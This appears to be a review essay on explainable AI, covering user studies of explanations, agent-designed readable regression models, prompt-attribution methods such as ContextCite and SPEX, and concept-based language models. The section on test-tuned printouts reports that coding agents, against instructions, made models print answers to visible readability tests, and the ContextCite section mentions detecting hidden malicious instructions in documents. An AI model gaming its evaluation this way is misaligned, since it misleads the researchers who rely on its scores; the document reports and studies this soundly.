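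A test can be too easy if it shows people the explanation of the same prediction they have to guess. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they took such a test. With signed attributions, all of them settled on adding up the bars and seeing which side was larger. For the loan applicant with both problems, a reader who adds 35 and 25 to the baseline of 10 gets the right answer, 70 percent, without learning that clearing the late payments would lower the risk by 50 points. With unsigned importance scores, some students looked only at which bar was longest and ignored the feature's value, a poor strategy because a feature's importance depends on its value.

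People can also predict a model's output well and be wrong about how it works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs with highlighted regions and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each graph. Because the researchers had written the AI's rule, they could set the share of highlighting that was in the right place to 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent.

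Accuracy was lower at 70 percent than at 100, but it did not fall further at 55, and the difference between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance, and some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. If this holds for real models, a small improvement on a faithfulness test may make no difference to readers, and a large one may help only those who already understand the format.

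### Decisions with and without explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks, is the best recent summary of how explanations affect decisions. People given an AI's prediction and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who saw the prediction alone. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that 0.09 difference is less than one point.

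Even this estimate may be too high, because the studies at high risk of bias found larger effects. Without them, it falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar past cases 0.07, and descriptions of what would change the prediction −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. A review of experiments with saliency maps, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), similarly found that features of the explanation had surprisingly little effect on the results, while the AI's accuracy had a strong effect.

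Reviews in medicine give mixed evidence that explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports positive effects on diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies. But most of these studies compared doctors before and after they got help, and the help often included the AI's prediction. In one of them, accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent with an AI system that displayed SmoothGrad maps, but the prediction alone might have raised it as much. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six, and worsened it in two.

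Making explanations more convincing does not seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30 percent of the people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones. This analysis was exploratory, but the result is plausible because a persuasive explanation gives people a reason to agree with the AI whether or not it is right.

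### Where explanations did help

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives a plausible reason for the mixed results, which is that some explanations tell people little they don't already know. It re-analysed two earlier experiments by estimating how much each explanation could add to what people knew. In the first, people had to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions, since few people know which words are typical of a fake review. In the other, people had to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Most readers can already see that "wonderful" is a positive word, so the explanations added little information and people's decisions hardly improved.

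Explanations also seem to help when people can check them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that analyses data and links each claim to the steps behind it. With the links, people judged correct claims more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate than they did with no explanation. For incorrect claims, the links also worked better than showing the chatbot's code, probably because the steps were easier to follow.

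*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. Participants overwhelmingly named the underlying documents as the most useful information, ahead of the AI's explanations. Those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations more, while the others tended to use its evidence more. These are self-reports, so they don't show which group made better decisions.

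A loan officer can similarly check whether an applicant paid late, but she cannot check whether late payments deserve 35 points. To learn when such numbers are misleading, she would need to know which loans later defaulted. Few experiments give participants this kind of feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI and found only ten in which participants got feedback on their performance during the main task.

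### Regression models written for AI agents

AI agents now do much of the data analysis that people used to do, so the reader of a model may be a language model. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, used coding agents to invent regression models for such readers. An agent edits a Python file that defines how a model fits data, makes predictions and prints a description of itself. A program then scores the model on accuracy and readability, and the agent uses the scores to try another idea. Nine runs with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex produced 467 models.

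The accuracy score came from 65 datasets, each cut to at most 1,000 examples and 50 features. The researchers ranked the 467 new models and 16 existing ones by their error on each dataset, averaged each model's ranks, and divided the average by the number of models. A score of 0.16 therefore means an average rank of about 77th out of 483.

The readability score came from 200 tests in which a language model, GPT-4o, saw only the printed description and had to answer a question about the fitted model:

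| Kind of question | Tests |
|---|---|
| Which features matter, and in which direction | 32 |
| What the model predicts for a given input | 43 |
| How the prediction changes when an input changes | 32 |
| Which input would produce a given prediction | 28 |
| How the model is built, such as where its thresholds are | 28 |
| What the model predicts when the data follow a complicated formula | 37 |

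Suppose the printout is 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. If x₀ is 2 and the other features are 0, the prediction is 5.97. A harder question is which x₀ would give a prediction of 8.95, and the answer is 3. The agents could see the results of 43 tests while they worked, and the researchers kept the other 157 for the final scores.

| Model | Error rank (lower is better) | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
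| TabPFN | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM (invented by an agent) | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (invented by an agent) | 0.36 | 80% |
| Linear regression and a small decision tree | 0.60 to 0.82 | 69% and 66% |

TabPFN's low readability score is unsurprising, because it is a tabular foundation model with no short formula to print. The comparison with linear regression is more impressive, because HingeEBM was about as readable to GPT-4o as linear regression and far more accurate.

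The new models also helped agents with whole analyses. Singh and colleagues gave four agents a package of ten of them and tested the agents on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question. Average scores rose by 73 percent for the weakest agent, by 47 and 32 percent for the next two, and by 8 percent for the strongest. Recommending existing packages of readable models in the same words changed the scores by less than 4 percent, so the gain did not come from the recommendation alone. GPT-4o also graded these analyses, comparing them with experts' work. Since the strongest agent gained least, today's better agents may gain even less.

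### Printouts tuned to the tests

Against their instructions, some agents cheated by making models print the answers to the 43 visible tests. The researchers caught them because these models scored much worse on the held-out tests. But the held-out tests cover the same six kinds of question, so they would not expose a printout that suits those kinds and leaves out everything else.

HingeEBM can mislead its readers because it predicts from curves with bends in them but prints a single slope for each feature. Suppose a borrower's predicted risk stays flat until her debt reaches 40 percent of her income, then rises one point for each additional percentage point. If the printout gives an average slope of 0.5, a borrower at 30 percent would wrongly conclude that paying off debt would lower her predicted risk. The printout is in effect a surrogate, so Rudin's objection to explanations that differ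 from the model applies to it. The agent designed the display separately from the predictor in eight of the package's ten models, though not all of these displays simplify this much. SmartAdditive, for example, prints a single coefficient only when a straight line fits the curve well, and a short table otherwise.

The scores also depend on the language model that takes the tests. HingeEBM passed only 50 percent when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o. This was partly because GPT-5.4 declined to answer when the printout lacked the information, while GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. In a separate run where agents used GPT-5.4's scores from the start, one of the best models was a variant of linear regression that passed 73 percent of the held-out tests. Ordinary linear regression passed 69 percent and had the same error rank.

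### From language models to people

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well their tests measure readability for people. The tests may still partly reflect it, because neither people nor language models can answer a question if the printout leaves out the information needed, and short formulas are easier for both to work through.

But people and language models have different strengths as readers. Explainable Boosting Machines did poorly in these tests because they print long tables of numbers, and with GPT-5.4 their score fell to about zero. People usually see the same tables as curves, which the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey read more accurately than SHAP plots. A designer who followed the language model's scores would have discarded the format that worked better for people. Conversely, a language model can read a hundred coefficients, which a person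 may not have the patience to do.

Even a printout that people could use to answer all 200 questions might not help them catch errors. The tests measure simulatability, and in the apartment experiments the people who were best at simulating the model were among the worst at correcting it. A similar experiment with HingeEBM's printout in place of the two-feature formula would more directly test the printout's value to people.

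## Applying the methods to language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One prompt can contain thousands of tokens, and they interact strongly. In "her acting never fails to impress", the word "fails" is part of a compliment only because "never" comes before it. The model also outputs text, while the methods in the earlier sections explain a single number. Nobody has found a small model that matches a whole language model. Even replacing a few layers of a small language model with formulas made it clearly worse at predicting text. Researchers therefore explain one answer at a time, study parts of the network, or train the model differently from the start.

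### Removing parts of a prompt

To turn an answer into a number, researchers can delete part of the prompt and calculate how probable the original answer still is. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that answer questions using supplied documents:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection, so that each sentence has an even chance of staying.
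3. Run the model on what is left and calculate the probability p of the original answer.
4. Repeat this 32 to 256 times, then use the lasso to fit a linear formula to log(p/(1 − p)), with the presence or absence of each sentence as the features.

The coefficients are the attributions. The method is close to LIME, but it weights every altered prompt equally. The lasso needs few queries because most answers depend on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 queries were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

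Deleting many sentences at once also deals with repetition. Suppose two sentences state the same fact. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so a method that removes one sentence at a time gives both a score of zero. Random deletion removes both from a quarter of the prompts, which makes the answer less probable in those prompts, so both sentences get nonzero scores.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by measuring how much the answer's probability fell when they removed the top-ranked sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random deletions. On three datasets and two small models, ContextCite with 32 queries matched or beat removing sentences one at a time, gradients, text similarity and attention weights, which are the numbers a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on one model but did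 poorly on the other.

The scores show which sentences led to an answer, not whether those sentences support it. A sentence that the model misreads should therefore still get a high score. The scores can also help detect attacks. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in a document, ContextCite ranked the hidden text first more than 95 percent of the time. This is an easy case, though, because an instruction that takes over the whole answer has a very large effect.

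### Searching for interactions

A linear formula has the same problem with "never fails" that LIME has with "not bad". It gives each word a positive weight, even though only the combination is praise. Adding a term for every combination is impractical, since 100 words form 79 million groups of up to five.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the important groups without listing them all. They write the model's output as

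output = Σ F(T) × (−1)^(number of parts in T that are missing)

The sum covers every group T of parts of the prompt, and F(T) is the strength of that group's effect. This is a kind of Fourier transform. For the loan model, if we count a feature as missing when it is 0, the strengths are 32.5 for the empty group, 17.5 for late payments, 12.5 for debt and 7.5 for the pair. An EBM gives the same four numbers.

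SPEX works only if nearly all the strengths are close to zero. It chooses its altered prompts so that the groups fall into 256 bins, and it can calculate only the total for each bin from the outputs. Because few groups matter, many bins contain just one large strength. SPEX then repeats the queries with certain words switched between present and missing. A switch reverses the sign of a group's contribution if the group contains an odd number of the switched words. SPEX identifies the group from the pattern of signs, much as an error-correcting code recovers a garbled message.

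This takes about 20,000 queries for a 100-word prompt. The number grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, so a 1,000-word prompt needs about 30,000, but running a large model even 20,000 times for one explanation takes a great deal of computation.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation by using the fact that when a group of words has a strong effect, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, dropping one member from a strong group left another strong group more than 80 percent of the time. Boosted trees are good at learning such patterns because they can find one word's effect first and then add the words that interact with it. ProxySPEX therefore queries the model on random selections of the prompt, fits boosted trees to the outputs, calculates the exact strength F(T) of each group in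 the trees, and keeps about 200 of the largest.

| Method | Queries for one explanation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | As good as or better than four simpler methods |
| SPEX | About 20,000 for 100 parts | Up to 20% higher than methods without interactions |
| ProxySPEX | About a tenth as many as SPEX for equal faithfulness | About 15 to 25% higher than the lasso |

In the last two rows, faithfulness is the R-squared between the explanation's predictions and the model's outputs on new random selections. The speedup is about threefold for a small sentiment model and fivefold for an image-captioning model, which is smaller than the reduction in queries.

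Shapley values do badly on this measure. Butler and colleagues cite results in which SHAP's R-squared was below zero. The loan model illustrates one possible reason. With neither problem as the baseline, the Shapley formula is 10 + 35L + 25D, which is exact when both features are present or both are missing. But its R-squared over all four cases is 0.78, compared with 0.89 for the best additive formula. In a long prompt, nearly every random selection includes about half the features, which is far from the two cases Shapley values have to match, where all the features are present or all are missing.

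Because ProxySPEX uses boosted trees, it can miss two words that matter only in combination, as the two credit bureaus' reports did in the exclusive-or example. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the method performs worse when groups of words with strong effects contain no smaller groups with strong effects. A list of 200 interactions is also not much of an explanation for a person. And because the test uses prompts with many missing words, a high score does not show that the explanation would hold if someone reworded the prompt naturally.

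Individual interactions can still suggest what to test. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92 percent of the time. SHAP attributed the errors mainly to the word "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction between both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle. A researcher could check this by replacing the trolley with another vehicle.

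### SHAP on internal features

Researchers can also apply attribution methods inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers usually name each feature after the texts that activate it most, but those texts do not show how the feature affects the output.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, from October 2026, compared SHAP values with such effects in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The researchers trained two classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the features, and calculated SHAP values for both. They then increased each of 116 features inside the language model and measured the change in its preference for the word "wonderful"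 over "awful".

SHAP values for the logistic regression correlated modestly with the size of the measured effects and hardly at all with their direction. SHAP values for the neural network had similar correlations, 0.28 for size and −0.16 for direction, and neither classifier's correlation with direction was statistically significant. The logistic regression's weights correlated more strongly with direction (0.41). For the neural network, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with one another much more (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects.

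Part of the problem may be the set-up rather than SHAP. The SHAP values explained the classifiers, but the interventions changed the language model, and a classifier can rely on a feature that the language model hardly uses. The researchers had also averaged the SHAP values over many sentences. When they instead used each sentence's own SHAP values and switched off the features active in that sentence, the correlation with direction was positive but weak for both classifiers (0.14 and 0.09).

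### Training a model to be explained

Madsen and colleagues argue that explanations added after training are unreliable because nothing in training makes them true. In August 2026 they proposed two conditions for a faithful attribution:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict, within a set tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input or an internal feature.
- **Validity:** the model's training included the kind of altered state that the change produces.

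The first condition fails when a reader uses a debt attribution of +30 to predict the effect of paying off a little debt, and the second fails when deletion tests use greyed-out photographs.

Their 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion model. It learns to fill in randomly masked tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, whereas most language models predict each token from the ones before it. A mask is therefore a natural way to represent missing information, and Madsen and colleagues use it as the baseline for integrated gradients. This meets the validity condition at both ends of the path but less clearly in between, where the inputs are blends of a mask and a word. The model did not see such blends in training.

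The other change is a concept module just before the output. It splits the network's internal state into three parts, so the score for each possible token is exactly

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

If the score for "goal" were 6, for example, the concept "football" might contribute 3.5, unnamed concepts 1.5 and the remainder 1. To train the named concepts, the researchers built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts. The model learns about three times as many unnamed concepts by itself. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each prediction.

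Concepts account for about 88 percent of the size of the scores, but some of these concepts are unnamed, so the share that readers can name is smaller. The sum also explains only the last step. It shows that "football" raised the score for "goal", but not how the earlier layers classified the text as being about football. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not make the whole network understandable.

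Exact sums did not guarantee control either. When the researchers tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its earlier layers, about a third of the concepts never became active, because the model's training had included no such additions. After they trained the model on these additions, steering scored 1.15 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept and text quality. Naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before that training.

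To measure how much the concept module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, varying the computing power about a thousandfold. As computing power increased, prediction error fell at least as fast with the module as without it, which is good evidence that the penalty does not grow over that range. One reason is that the module makes up 89 percent of the smallest models, which holds them back, but only 4 percent of Steerling. There is no 8-billion-parameter version without the module, so the full-size comparison is with other developers' models. The table gives average benchmark scores.

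| Model | Base model, seven benchmarks | After instruction tuning, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B (also a diffusion model) | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which probably explains part of the gap. Madsen and colleagues report that the base model is within about 10 percent of its peers' average. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, Steerling is about 26 percent below the average of the five models in the table. It shows that a language model of this kind can work, but it does not yet show that such a model can match the best open models of its size.

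### Language models that help to make simple ones

For a narrow task, a language model may be needed only during training. Aug-imodels, a framework that Chandan Singh and colleagues published in 2023, uses one to improve linear models and decision trees for classifying text. The linear version gives every short phrase a weight calculated from the language model's numerical representation of the phrase, so a phrase missing from the training data gets a weight similar to those of phrases with similar meanings. It can treat "never fails" as one phrase but misses interactions between distant words. The tree version uses a language model to suggest related phrases for each question in the tree. The finished models run without the language model, and a reader can check a prediction by adding up weights or following a path through the tree.

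*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (Pan, Meng and Suk, 2026) turns a tabular predictor into a language model that generates explanations of its estimates. The original predictor estimates how much taking an advanced mathematics course would raise a pupil's chance of going to a four-year college. The researchers used accumulated local effects to divide each estimate into a baseline, contributions from the pupil's characteristics, and a remainder. For one pupil, the baseline was 22.9 points, attending a private school subtracted 4.6, below-average family status added 3.8, and the final estimate was 21.5.

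A larger language model turned each breakdown into prose, and a program rejected any text whose numbers did not match the breakdown. The researchers then trained a model with 2 billion parameters on these texts. Given only a pupil's characteristics, this smaller model must produce the estimate, the breakdown and the explanation on an ordinary laptop.

On 1,834 new pupils, 98.8 percent of the explanations passed the audit, but the audit compares them with the small model's own breakdown, not with the original predictor. The small model and the original predictor gave the same top reason for 80.6 percent of pupils, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.71. The small model recommended the course to all 34 pupils for whom the original predictor recommended against it.

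Simulations with known answers show that passing the audit is little evidence that an explanation's reasons are right. When Pan and colleagues trained the small model on a realistic, noisy predictor, 99.8 percent of its explanations passed, even though about a quarter of the characteristics it cited had no influence on the true effect. In the simulation where the treatment harmed few people, the small model recommended treatment for everyone it harmed, while the noisy predictor had recommended it for 93 percent of them.

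Even a breakdown that matches the original predictor may not describe how the small model reached its own estimate. One test, based on the agreement condition, is to change one characteristic, such as family status, run the small model again, and check whether its estimate changes as its stated reasons imply.
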